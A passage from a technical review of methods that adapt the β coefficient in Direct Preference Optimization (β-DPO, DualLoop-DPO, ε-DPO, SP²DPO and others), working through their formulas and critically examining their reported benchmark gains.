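Raising β also has a different effect in DPO than in RLHF, where the KL penalty is an explicit part of the reward and a higher β pulls the model back towards the reference model. In DPO, the gradient on a pair with a single label increases the margin for any positive β, so a higher β can slow the margin's growth but not reverse it. Only conflicts between pairs, or between labels on the same pair, can bring a margin back down.

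### How β-DPO adjusts β and filters pairs

Wu and colleagues based β-DPO on the implicit reward margin instead of the KL divergence. They first tested how the best β depends on the gap in quality between the two replies in each pair. Their "low-gap" data was the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, where the two replies are often about equally good. For the "high-gap" data, they kept each chosen reply and replaced the rejected one with a reply from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' replies with the chosen replies in the test set.

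On the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of Pythia-1.4B from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, a higher β improved the win rate. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small β suits low-gap pairs, which are informative, but leads to overfitting on high-gap pairs.

Besides changing the gap in quality, the swap brought in rejected replies from a model much like the ones being trained, so DPO was lowering the probability of the kind of text those models already wrote. A small β might do more damage with these replies even if the gap in quality were the same.

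To act on the finding, β-DPO computes M = β₀Δ for each pair, where β₀ is a base value, usually 0.1. It then sets one β for the whole batch:

β = [1 + α × (mean M in the batch − M₀)] × β₀.

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment, and M₀ is a running mean of M. After each batch, M₀ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new batch's mean. Suppose β₀ is 0.1, α is 0.6 and M₀ is 1. A batch with a mean of 1.5 gets β = (1 + 0.6 × 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.13, and a batch with a mean of 0.5 gets 0.07. Since M₀ follows the batch means, β never stays far from β₀ for long.

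The method also filters each batch, because a few extreme pairs could distort the mean. It weights each pair by a bell curve centred on M₀, whose width is the running standard deviation of M, then draws 80% of the batch at random according to these weights, or 51 pairs out of 64. A pair two standard deviations from M₀ has about 14% of the weight of a pair at M₀, and a pair three standard deviations away has about 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that pairs with a very low M are mislabelled and that the model can learn little more from pairs with a very high M.

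### Results, and what the filter contributed

The table shows win rates on the Anthropic data for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Adjusted β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

The full method, which combines filtering with an adjusted β, raised the win rate by 4.0 points for the 410-million-parameter model and 5.6 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. For Pythia-1.4B, it raised the win rate from 42.8% to 48.7%. Filtering alone produced most of the gain in the smallest model, where adjusting β added only about one point. In the largest model, adjusting β added about twice as much as filtering.

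β-DPO was also steadier when the models sampled their answers more randomly. On summaries of Reddit posts, ordinary DPO's win rate dropped to 25% at a sampling temperature of 1, while β-DPO kept 54%. But Wu and colleagues give 0.1 as their default β, and Rafailov and colleagues had used 0.5 for the same task. If the baseline ran at 0.1, a better fixed value might have closed some of that gap.

Results on larger models are less clear. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral 7B Instruct, but Mistral's raw win rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%. All three changes are within the ±4.9-point margin of sampling error for a difference between independent results on this benchmark, though these results are not independent because they share prompts.

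One of Wu and colleagues' checks seems inconsistent with their formula. They replaced the running mean with fixed values of M₀, and M₀ = 10 gave a win rate of 56.8%, almost as good as the 57.1% from the running mean. But every margin is zero at the start of training, so with α = 0.6 and M₀ = 10 the formula gives β = (1 − 6) × 0.1 = −0.5. A negative β trains the model to prefer the rejected answers, and a model trained that way is unlikely to score 56.8%. The code probably set a minimum value for β. If so, much of the run may have used a small, nearly constant β and still done almost as well as the run with the running mean.

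### One β per batch against one per pair

If the best β depends on the gap between two answers, each pair could have its own β. Wu and colleagues tested this on mixtures of low-gap and high-gap data, replacing the batch mean in the formula with each pair's own M. The per-pair version had a lower win rate than both ordinary DPO and the batch version. With 10% high-gap pairs, the win rates were 49.2%, 50.2% and 57.7% respectively. With 40%, they were 16.8%, 29.2% and 34.9%.

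The per-pair version may have done so badly because β varies much more between single pairs than between batches. If M has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs and α is 0.6, the mean of a random batch of 64 has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so β typically moves by about 15%. For single pairs, it typically moves by 120%. The formula makes β negative for any pair whose M is more than 1.67 below the running mean, which would be about a fifth of them. Even with a floor under β, those pairs would contribute almost nothing, while pairs at the other extreme would get several times the usual β.

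Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, makes the same criticism of the batch rule, that its linear formula can produce a negative β. Rho also objects that the filter discards useful pairs and that one β for a mixed batch is a compromise. The compromise is severe when batches are random. In data with 40% high-gap pairs, a batch of 64 usually contains between 22 and 30 of them, so every batch gets nearly the same β, which suits neither kind of pair. It is therefore surprising that the batch version gained nearly six points over ordinary DPO on that mixture. Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as a comparison of two forms of β-DPO, which normally includes the filter, so the filter may account for part of the gain.

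All three methods also did far worse on the 40% mixture than on the 10% one. The batch rule recovered only about six of the 21 points that ordinary DPO lost. Judging by the team's first experiment, more high-gap data needs a higher fixed β, but the comparison did not include a fixed β tuned to each mixture.

A second test used SimPO, a related loss that needs no reference model, and measured each pair's reward gap with a separate reward model. On Llama 3, the length-controlled win rate was 53.7% with a fixed β, 54.9% with the batch rule and 49.1% with the per-pair rule. Per-pair adjustment again lowered the win rate, while the benefit of the batch rule shrank to about one percentage point. Both tests used the same linear formula, so they don't rule out a gentler per-pair adjustment.

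### β-DPO in other researchers' experiments

Other teams have had mixed results with β-DPO. Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and found that β-DPO outperformed the other existing methods, including ordinary DPO, but was about 5% behind Rho's own method. *DynamicPO* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, found that applying β-DPO's rule directly made performance worse. Lee and colleagues, who developed a per-pair alternative, object that β-DPO's behaviour depends on how many pairs the hardware processes at once.

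Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) report the worst result for β-DPO in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama models on HelpSteer3 and used a reward model to compare each method's answers with those of a matched DPO model. On 800 prompts, β-DPO won about 25% of comparisons at 1 billion parameters and about 9% at 8 billion. At the larger size, its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's.

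Khorasani and colleagues made the adjustment 20 times as sensitive as in the original rule, because they multiplied α by the raw margin Δ instead of by β₀Δ, and their β₀ was 0.05. Their α of 0.2 therefore corresponds to 4 in the original formula. With that formula, Wu and colleagues found the best values between 0.6 and 1 and tested nothing above 2. Khorasani and colleagues tried three values of α, only on the smaller model, and 0.2 was the lowest. They trained each model with one seed.

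The experiment therefore provides little evidence about β-DPO as it was originally run, but it does suggest how badly the method can go wrong when α is on the wrong scale. A developer who copies α from one codebase to another runs the same risk as one who copies β between papers with different loss functions.

### DualLoop-DPO

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines the KL controller with a second adjustment based on uncertainty. The method, DualLoop-DPO, keeps a base value of β and multiplies it for each batch:

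β for the batch = base β × (1 + λH),

where H is the batch's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is, and λ is 4. This is the fast loop. With a base of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.5, β is 0.1 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.3. Chai's reasoning is that the gradient on an uncertain pair is proportional to β, so a low β learns too little from it.

The slow loop changes the base value:

new base β = base β × exp(η × (smoothed KL − target) / target),

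with η = 0.01 and a target of 0.04. The smoothing is a running average, so one unusual batch has little effect. If the smoothed divergence is 0.08, twice the target, the base rises by 1% per step. At the start of training the divergence is zero, and the base falls by 1% per step. The controller does nothing while the divergence is within 10% of the target, and it keeps the base between 0.05 and 2.

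Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 pairs from UltraFeedback for 120 steps of four pairs each, with one seed. Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared answers to 200 held-out prompts. Averaged over both judges, DualLoop-DPO won 86% of comparisons against fixed-β DPO, 86% against a version that changed β on a preset schedule, and 87% against the model before this training.

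These figures are hard to reconcile. Chai chose the fixed β of 0.2 in a sweep on 50 prompts, where the model trained with it beat the untrained model 92% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini and 84% according to Gemini, or 88% on average. DualLoop-DPO beat the untrained model 87% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two models with such similar win rates against the same opponent should split their comparisons almost evenly, yet DualLoop-DPO won 86% of them. Sampling error on 50 prompts is large, but even if the fixed-β model's true win rate was only 79%, DualLoop-DPO's expected win rate against it would be about 64%. Either the judges' preferences were strongly inconsistent or the two sets of comparisons differed in some other way.

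Another problem is that the sweep covered only β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.2 was the best. With a base of 0.1, DualLoop-DPO raises β above 0.2 whenever the entropy exceeds 0.25. Its advantage could therefore come from a higher average β, with no benefit from the adjustment. A run at a fixed 0.3 or 0.5 would have tested that. Chai did test the parts of the controller separately, and the win rate fell from 86% to 78% without the smoothing and to 80% without the fast loop.

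The judges disagreed most when comparing DualLoop-DPO with other adaptive methods. GPT-4o-mini preferred it to β-DPO 91% of the time, and Gemini only 64%. The figures were the same against Lee and colleagues' per-pair method. Chai attributes the disagreement to differences of style between answers of nearly equal quality. That may be right, but the judges must have disagreed on at least 27% of prompts in each comparison. Both favoured DualLoop-DPO, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the choice of judge.

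On other data, DualLoop-DPO beat the fixed-β model in 86% of comparisons on prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of general requests, and in 75% on a test of flattery and false premises. On safety prompts from the Anthropic dataset, it won 83% of comparisons with the fixed-β model but only 30.5% with the untrained one. In the judges' view, all the DPO versions made the model less safe, though adjusting β made the decline smaller.

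### Whether raising β reduces drift

The slow loop raises β when the model has moved too far, on the assumption that a higher β restrains it. The fast loop raises β to make the model learn more from a batch. According to Chai's abstract, a high β causes excessive drift. Both effects occur, because a larger β strengthens the updates on a pair while the pair's margin is small and weakens them once the margin has grown.

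Differentiating the gradient's size, βσ(−βΔ), with respect to β shows that raising β enlarges the gradient until βΔ × σ(βΔ) equals 1, at βΔ of about 1.28, and shrinks it beyond that point. There, the model gives the right ordering a probability of 78%. With β = 0.1, this corresponds to a margin of about 13. A controller that raises β early in training, while most margins are small, therefore speeds up the drift it is meant to stop.

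AdamW removes less of this effect than it does for a constant β, because its running average of gradient size covers roughly a thousand steps by default. If β jumps from one batch to the next, that average barely changes, and the batch with the higher β contributes more to the weight updates. In Chai's 120 steps, the average would have had little time to adjust even to a slow change in β.

β-DPO has the same problem. Wu and colleagues lower β on batches with small margins and describe this as a more aggressive update. But while βΔ is below 1.28, lowering β weakens the immediate update. A lower β eventually allows a larger margin only if it stays low, and β-DPO sets a new β for every batch.

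The slow loop assumes that raising β reduces drift. Over a whole run, this holds only when β is above the value at which Kruzhilov found that drift peaks. A controller that started below that value with too much drift would raise β and increase the drift further. Most published values of β are too high for this to happen, so in practice the danger is more likely to come early in training.

### What these methods automate

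Each method replaces one choice with several.

| Method | What it measures | What the developer still sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues' controller | KL divergence | KL target, starting β, gain, limit on the error |
| β-DPO | mean implicit reward margin | β₀, α, share of pairs kept, momentum of the running mean |
| DualLoop-DPO | entropy and KL divergence | KL target, starting β, λ, η, smoothing, dead band, two limits on β |

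The extra settings would be acceptable if their defaults worked everywhere, but this has not been shown. Wu and colleagues found that α worked best between 0.6 and 1, which is encouraging. They also say that performance is not sensitive to the filter, but in their appendix they got the best results by dropping 30% of pairs for Pythia-2.8B and 50% for Pythia-410M, and they advise tuning the proportion for each application. They list automatic tuning as future work. Chai tuned the controller's settings on UltraFeedback, which is also the source of the main test, and notes that nobody has tested them at larger scales.

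β-DPO does not search for a good β₀ at all. In the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues, the best β on the Dolci data was 0.01 or lower. To get there from a β₀ of 0.1 with α = 0.6, the batch mean would have to stay 1.5 below the running mean, which is impossible for long because the running mean follows it down. DualLoop-DPO can move further, but its lower limit of 0.05 is above the best value that Mahadik and colleagues found on either of their datasets.

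A KL controller with wider limits could in principle reach any β. It would still make runs with different seeds end at similar distances from the reference model, which is why Ziegler and colleagues built it. Choosing that distance would require a sweep over KL targets, scored by the same judges as a sweep over β. The sweep might be worthwhile if one KL target suited many models and datasets better than one β does. None of these studies tested that, or compared an adaptive method at its default settings with a sweep of fixed β on several models and datasets.

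## Trials of a separate β for each preference pair

β-DPO gives every pair in a batch the same β. When Wu and colleagues set β from each pair's own margin instead, the results were worse than with ordinary DPO. Later per-pair methods use other signals. ε-DPO tests how the model's preference would respond to a small change in β, while SP²DPO relies on grades that other language models give each pair before training.

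### How ε-DPO chooses β for a pair

For each pair, Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether a slightly different β would have separated the two answers better. Training a model at each β to find out would cost as much as a sweep, so they estimate those models from logits, the raw scores that a language model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. With a small constant ε, the estimates are:

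- for a lower β, β/(1 + ε), logits of (1 + ε) × current model − ε × reference model
- for a higher β, β/(1 − ε), logits of (1 − ε) × current model + ε × reference model.

The lower β gives a model slightly further from the reference than the current one, and the higher β gives one slightly closer. The next section derives this mixing rule. DPO already runs the current and reference models on both answers, so the estimates need no extra passes.

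ε-DPO then compares the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one at the three values of β. If the log-odds fall steadily as β rises, the pair gets the lower β. If they rise steadily, it gets the higher one. Otherwise its β stays the same. After the update, the average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next batch.

Suppose the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". The reference model gives these answers probabilities of 50% and 25%, and the current model gives them 60% and 15%. The log-odds of "blue" over "green" are ln 2, or 0.693, under the reference model and ln 4, or 1.386, under the current model. With ε = 0.01, the log-odds are 1.393 at the lower β (1.01 × 1.386 − 0.01 × 0.693) and 1.379 at the higher β (0.99 × 1.386 + 0.01 × 0.693). The log-odds fall as β rises, so a pair that started at β = 0.01 gets a new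 β of 0.01/1.01, or 0.0099.

If 80 of the 128 pairs in a batch get the lower value and 48 get the higher value of 0.0101, the next batch starts from the average over all 128 pairs, 0.009976, which is 0.24% below the previous starting value. With the same split in every batch, β would fall to about a third of its original value in one pass through 60,000 pairs.

The method assumes that the current model is the best one for the current β, which is untrue early in training. Lee and colleagues suspect that this assumption is why larger values of ε gave lower win rates at the start of a run.

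### The influence of answer length

For one-token answers, the test depends only on the sign of the margin Δ. β decreases if the current model favours the chosen answer more than the reference model does, and increases if the current model favours it less.

Longer answers bring in another quantity. At each token of an answer, the current and reference models have a KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. Let D be the sum of these divergences over the whole answer. Differentiating the mixed model's log-probabilities shows that, for small ε, the method lowers β when

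Δ > D(chosen) − D(rejected)

and raises it when Δ is smaller than that difference. Each divergence is zero or positive, so D tends to grow with length. Suppose the divergence averages 0.25 per token, the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 40. The difference is then 50 − 10 = 40, and a pair with a margin of 30 gets a higher β although the model has already learned to favour the right answer. With the lengths swapped, the threshold is −40 and the same margin leads to a lower β.

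Lee and colleagues take a preference that rises with β as a sign that the pair confuses the model. In support of this, pairs in the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data whose preference rose with β had smaller average margins than those whose preference fell. But the four example pairs in their appendix also fit a simpler description, since β went up when the chosen answer was longer and down when it was shorter. Four pairs picked for their extreme margins can't show how much length matters in general. An easy check would be to compare the direction of each β change with the length difference across a whole dataset.

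Two of those examples do support their criticism of β-DPO, which treats a wide margin as a sign of a large gap in quality. In one pair, about the singer Bessie Smith's background, the chosen reply only offered links while the rejected one told a life story. The label looks wrong, yet the model's implicit reward margin was 88.0. In the other, about making baguettes, the rejected reply recommended a guide without providing one, yet the margin was −43.2. By β-DPO's reasoning, the first pair should get a high β and the second a low one, but ε-DPO did the opposite.

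### What ε-DPO achieved

The main experiments started from instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 models. For each model, the preference pairs consisted of its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, labelled by PairRM, a small model that ranks answers. Wu and colleagues also tested SimPO, a loss that uses no reference model, which is included in the table below.

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
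|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before DPO | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, before DPO | 17.1% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B, ε-DPO | 35.6% | 29.6% | 17.2% | 7.8 |

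On Llama 3, ε-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 6.1 points above DPO's and 3.0 points above the 43.4% that Wu and colleagues reported for β-DPO. Only the first gap exceeds the ±4.9 points of sampling error for independent results on this benchmark. The MT-Bench score did not change. On Mistral, ε-DPO had the best length-controlled win rate, but SimPO beat it on raw win rate and on Arena-Hard, where five other methods also beat it.

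MT-Bench may be too coarse to show such differences. *AdaDPO* (2026), which proposes another variant of DPO, says that a 0.02-point gap on MT-Bench is too small for an 80-question test to resolve.

Only the ε-DPO scores came from new training runs. Lee and colleagues copied the scores for DPO, SimPO and the other loss functions from the paper that introduced SimPO, and the β-DPO score from Wu and colleagues. For ε-DPO, they tried four learning rates and three values of ε, with a starting β of 0.01, the best value for DPO in the SimPO paper's sweep. The experiments therefore don't show whether ε-DPO would recover from a poor starting β.

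It is also unclear whether the per-pair adjustment caused the gain. With ε = 0.01, the higher β is only 2% above the lower one, so the method treats all pairs within a batch almost identically. Drift in the batch average can change β far more over a run. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to controlling β for individual pairs, but giving every pair the batch average might have worked just as well.

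Lee and colleagues did compare methods under matched conditions in a smaller experiment. They trained Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic data with starting β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and used PairRM to compare its replies with the chosen replies in the test set. ε-DPO achieved a higher best win rate than DPO. It also achieved higher win rates at a given KL divergence than TR-DPO, which keeps β fixed and updates the reference model during training.

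### Later scores for ε-DPO

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes ε-DPO in its comparison. Its ε-DPO scores for the two models in the table above are identical to the original ones on both AlpacaEval measures and MT-Bench, so they can't count as a replication.

In their results for two models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate on Mistral was 22.0% for ε-DPO, 15.7% for β-DPO and 15.1% for DPO. On Llama 3, the rates were 26.0%, 23.5% and 18.2% respectively.

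Liao and colleagues also ran six static benchmarks on the instruction-tuned models. On Llama 3, ε-DPO averaged 24.6 and DPO 23.5. On Mistral, ε-DPO averaged 17.1 and DPO 16.6. Two-thirds of the gain on Llama 3 came from a single test of multi-step reasoning, so ε-DPO's advantage on tests with fixed answers is small and uneven.

### How SP²DPO grades pairs before training

He and colleagues assign each pair's β before training and never change it. They want clear failures, such as a dangerous or false answer, to shape the model more strongly than differences of tone. Three language models, Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, grade each pair under three differently worded prompts. Each gives the size of the difference between the answers, from 0 to 1, and its confidence that the difference is real and the label correct. The prompts tell the graders to ignore length and to give low confidence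 to debatable labels. The formula is

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence.

In the default version, SP²DPO takes each grader's median product over the three prompts, converts it to a β, and averages the three results.

In one of their examples, the user asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The chosen answer advises against it, while the rejected one suggests national parks and zoos. The median products were 0.855, 0.855 and 0.81, which give an average β of 0.257. In another pair, the user asks for an image of a dog, and both answers say the model can't show one and recommend an image search. That pair gets a β of 0.059.

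The graders also label the kind of difference, such as safety, factuality or style, but the formula does not use this label. A difference in style would therefore get the same β as a difference in safety of the same size and certainty.

### Why a per-pair β is not a weight on the loss

It might seem simpler to keep one β and multiply the loss on important pairs by a weight, but He and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, rules out fixed weights as a substitute. For a pair trained at a common value b to behave like one trained at its own β, the two gradients must match, which requires

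weight = β(1 + e^(bΔ)) / (b(1 + e^(βΔ))).

The answer depends on Δ, which changes throughout training, unless β equals b.

When both margins are zero, the vulture pair's gradient is 4.4 times the dog pair's. The gradients are equal when both margins reach 9.3, and at a margin of 20 the vulture pair's gradient is only about a ninth of the dog pair's. A fixed weight of 4.4 on the vulture pair would instead keep the ratio at 4.4 whenever the margins were equal. Kruzhilov's runs had mean margins of 12 at β = 0.3 and 29 at β = 0.04, so such margins can occur in practice. AdamW doesn't change the balance between pairs within a batch, because it rescales their combined gradient for each weight in the model.

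This complicates He and colleagues' claim that a high β enforces a preference more strongly. The model learns the vulture pair quickly, after which that pair has little further effect on training. The model needs a margin of 11.5 on that pair to predict a 95% chance that the chosen answer wins, but a margin of 50 on the dog pair, where the choice hardly matters. If training continued long enough, the model could move further on the trivial pair. A weight for each pair, alone or combined with a β, would come closer to the stated aim.

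A low β helps protect against wrong labels, because the size of the gradient on a pair can never exceed its β, however far the model is from fitting the label. A pair gets a β of 0.03 if the graders have no confidence in its label, which limits its gradient to a tenth of the maximum for a pair with a β of 0.3.

### SP²DPO's results on four models

He and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows length-controlled win rates. The random control gave each pair a fixed β drawn uniformly from 0.03 to 0.3.

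| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4.81% | 38.96% | 13.68% | 30.65% |
| Random β per pair | 6.02% | 39.35% | not run | 32.02% |
| DPO, best of three β values | 7.45% | 41.08% | 32.57% | 34.80% |
| SP²DPO, default version | 6.82% | 41.02% | not run | 34.19% |
| SP²DPO, best version | 7.55% | 42.15% | 31.23% | 34.19% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the best version of SP²DPO scored higher than tuned DPO by 0.10 points for Qwen and 1.07 for Gemma, but lower by 1.34 for Mistral and 0.61 for Llama. He and colleagues used the same benchmark to pick the best version of each method for each model. They chose from between 9 and 16 versions of SP²DPO but only three of DPO, with β set to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so SP²DPO had more chances of a lucky score. For Gemma, the 16 versions of SP²DPO averaged 41.08%, the same as tuned DPO's score.

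SP²DPO did poorly on Llama, where 14 of its 16 versions did worse than DPO at β = 0.5, the worst of the three values tried for DPO. On Mistral, its nine versions ranged from 20.98% to 31.23%, so the choice of grader and prompt can affect the result more than the choice of a single β that it replaces.

SP²DPO is mainly meant to avoid a sweep for each model, and its default version is the fairest test of that because it needs no selection. The default version scored lower than tuned DPO on all three models where He and colleagues ran it. DPO with β = 0.1 and no sweep would have scored higher than the default version on Qwen and Llama, and 0.43 points lower on Gemma. Grading the dataset took nine model calls per pair, or more than half a million in total, although other developers could reuse the grades.

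DPO might also have done better with a wider sweep of β. Its best β was 0.1 on both Qwen and Llama, the lowest value tested, whereas SP²DPO could use values as low as 0.03. For most model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues found that the best β on UltraFeedback was 0.04, the highest value in their grid. Neither team tested anything between 0.04 and 0.1.

The default version beat the random control by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.2 points, which suggests that the grades themselves have some value. But the experiment used one random draw and one training run per model, and each gap is small relative to the sampling error on 805 prompts. The random values also averaged 0.165 and were evenly spread, which may not be true of the graded values. Shuffling the graded values among the pairs would have kept the average and spread the same.

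### Adjusting targets with a reward model

Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO keeps a single β and weights the loss for each preference pair. It first trains a reward model on the preference data and uses it to estimate the reward gap h between the chosen and rejected answers. The weights change the target for the implicit reward margin from h, as in ordinary DPO, to c × h, where c is above 1 when the gap is small and below 1 when it is large. Rho describes this as having the effect of a low β on hard pairs, where the gap is small, and a high β on easy ones.

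Weights can change the target here because they depend on which answer is labelled "chosen". The weight is σ(ch)/σ(h). If the reward gap h is 0.5 and c is 4, a label that agrees with the reward model has a weight of 1.41. For a label that disagrees, h is −0.5 and the weight is 0.32. At this gap, labellers would agree with the reward model 62% of the time, but after weighting, agreeing labels make up 88% of the total weight. That raises the ideal implicit reward margin from 0.5 to 2. When a pair has only one label, the weight only scales the gradient, so the larger target requires many similar pairs with conflicting labels.

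The method therefore partly replaces the human labels with the reward model's scores when the choice between responses is close. This could help if the labellers are careless and hurt if the reward model is biased.

Rho's ablation tested the two adjustments separately on the Reddit summarisation task. Net win rate is the share of wins minus the share of losses, and a win counted only if the judge model chose the same summary in both orders. Against the untrained model, ordinary DPO had net win rates of 42% to 45% across sampling temperatures. Only reducing the targets on easy pairs gave 48% to 52%, while only increasing them on hard pairs gave 80% to 83%. The full method did about as well as only increasing the targets on hard pairs, except at temperature zero, where it led by a net 5.2 points in direct comparisons.

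These gains are much larger than those of ε-DPO or SP²DPO, and Rho tuned every method on data separate from the test set. For the DPO baseline, Rho tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. But setting c = 4 gives the same target margin as DPO at a quarter of the β, so a DPO baseline with β = 0.0025 would be needed to rule out the simpler explanation that most pairs benefited from a lower β.

### Other per-pair methods of 2026

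Several newer methods change the margin that each pair must reach. Liao and colleagues propose RMiPO, which measures how much more likely each answer becomes when the model sees the prompt. A generic reply such as "That's a great question" is likely with or without the prompt, so it scores low. If the chosen answer depends on the prompt much more than the rejected one does, the pair gets a small target margin. Otherwise it gets a large one, so the model keeps learning from that pair.

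RMiPO has no reference model but keeps a β. Its length-controlled win rates were 38.1% on instruction-tuned Mistral and 49.1% on Llama 3, where ε-DPO's was 46.4%. In Liao and colleagues' formula, β rescales the gradient and also appears inside the logistic function, where it affects saturation, although they argue that it only rescales the gradient. They acknowledge that RMiPO works only if β is already in a reasonable range.

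Khorasani and colleagues, in whose comparison β-DPO performed poorly, use annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer. Their method combines these ratings with a learned scale for each prompt, because preferences are less certain when a request is unclear. Most datasets have only one comparison per prompt, which is not enough to estimate each prompt's scale separately, so the researchers train a network on all the prompts together to predict the scales, and freeze it before DPO begins.

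*DA-DPO* (2026) applies a per-pair β to models that process images as well as text. It estimates each pair's difficulty in advance and scales β accordingly, to reduce overfitting on easy pairs. *MixDPO* (2026) instead treats the strength of preference as a random variable distributed across the population, so it needs no estimate for any particular pair. This differs from He and colleagues' random control, which fixes one arbitrary value for each pair.

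### How opposite rules can all report gains

The main methods disagree about which pairs should have a high β.

| Method | Signal | Where β is higher | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | average margin in the batch | wide margins | caution on easy pairs |
| ε-DPO | how the preference responds to β | preference rises with β, usually narrow margins | more learning from confusing pairs |
| SP²DPO | grades from language models | large, certain differences | stronger enforcement |

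The papers conflict partly because β affects both the strength of the first updates and the margin at which updates fade, and each paper tends to emphasise only one of these effects.

As the previous section showed, raising β strengthens the immediate update on a pair if its margin is below a threshold, and weakens it if the margin is above. At β-DPO's usual base value of 0.1, the threshold is about 13, so a higher β on wide-margin batches can reduce how much the model learns from easy pairs. At ε-DPO's starting value of 0.01, the threshold is 128, so a higher β on a confusing pair almost always increases how much the model learns from it. Both rules can therefore shift learning from easy pairs to hard ones, although they change β in opposite directions.

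SP²DPO is harder to reconcile with them. It gives clear pairs the strongest updates at first, and the balance shifts to subtle pairs only as the clear ones saturate, whereas Rho's results favour hard pairs from the start. But "clear" means different things in the two methods, so a pair with a difference that is obvious to a grader can still be one the model gets wrong.

Some of the reported gains may also come from a change in the average β over a run, which any rule can cause. A better average would help even if the rule assigned values to the wrong pairs. Extra tuning could explain other gains, since most of the new methods had more settings to search than their baselines. Several of the reported gains are within sampling error.

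A decisive experiment would fix the starting model and the preference data, record every β that a rule assigns, and compare five kinds of run:

- the rule as designed
- the same values shuffled among the pairs in each batch
- the batch average applied to every pair
- the rule reversed, so that pairs due a higher β get a lower one
- a constant β, tuned over a range at least as wide as the rule uses.

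If shuffling the β values among pairs made no difference, the spread of values would matter but not which pair received which. If giving every pair the batch average worked equally well, a schedule for a single β would be enough. If a constant β matched them all, the earlier gains probably came from tuning. Reversing the rule would directly test the disagreement between the methods, provided that the average β stayed the same.

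Each kind of run would need several seeds and the same number of tuning attempts, with separate prompts for selection and for the final comparison. To detect a three-point difference between two independent win rates near 50%, the experiment would need about 2,100 prompts to narrow the 95% interval for the difference to ±3 points, even before allowing for variation between seeds. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. The ε-DPO experiment should also use a larger ε, since 2% differences in β between pairs are probably too small for shuffling to have a visible effect.

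## Trials of setting the strength after training, and of losses without β

The methods in the last two sections adjust β while the model trains. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed training once and adjusting the regularisation strength as the model writes its answers. Other researchers have replaced the DPO loss with losses that should need less tuning, including one with no coefficient.

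### Mixing the trained and reference models

The method starts from the ideal model in the derivation of DPO, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing β by a number λ multiplies the exponent by λ, which gives

π₀(y|x) × [exp(r(x, y)/β)]^λ.

As in that derivation, exp(r(x, y)/β) is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, apart from a factor that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The ideal model for β/λ therefore has probabilities proportional to

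π₀(y|x) × (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^λ,

where π is the model trained at β. The reward has dropped out, so the two models are enough. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 gives the ideal model for half the original β.

Turning these proportions into probabilities would mean summing over every possible answer, which is the obstacle that DPO itself had to avoid. Liu and colleagues instead apply the rule one token at a time. Both models compute logits for the next token, and the system samples from the mixture

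λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits.

ε-DPO uses the same rule during training, with λ very close to 1.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with reference logits of (0, 0) and trained logits of (2, 0). At λ = 0.5, the mixed logits are (1, 0) and the first token has probability 0.73. At λ = 1 its probability is 0.88, and at λ = 2, where the logits are (4, 0), it is 0.98. If the model was trained with β = 0.1, these mixtures correspond to β values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

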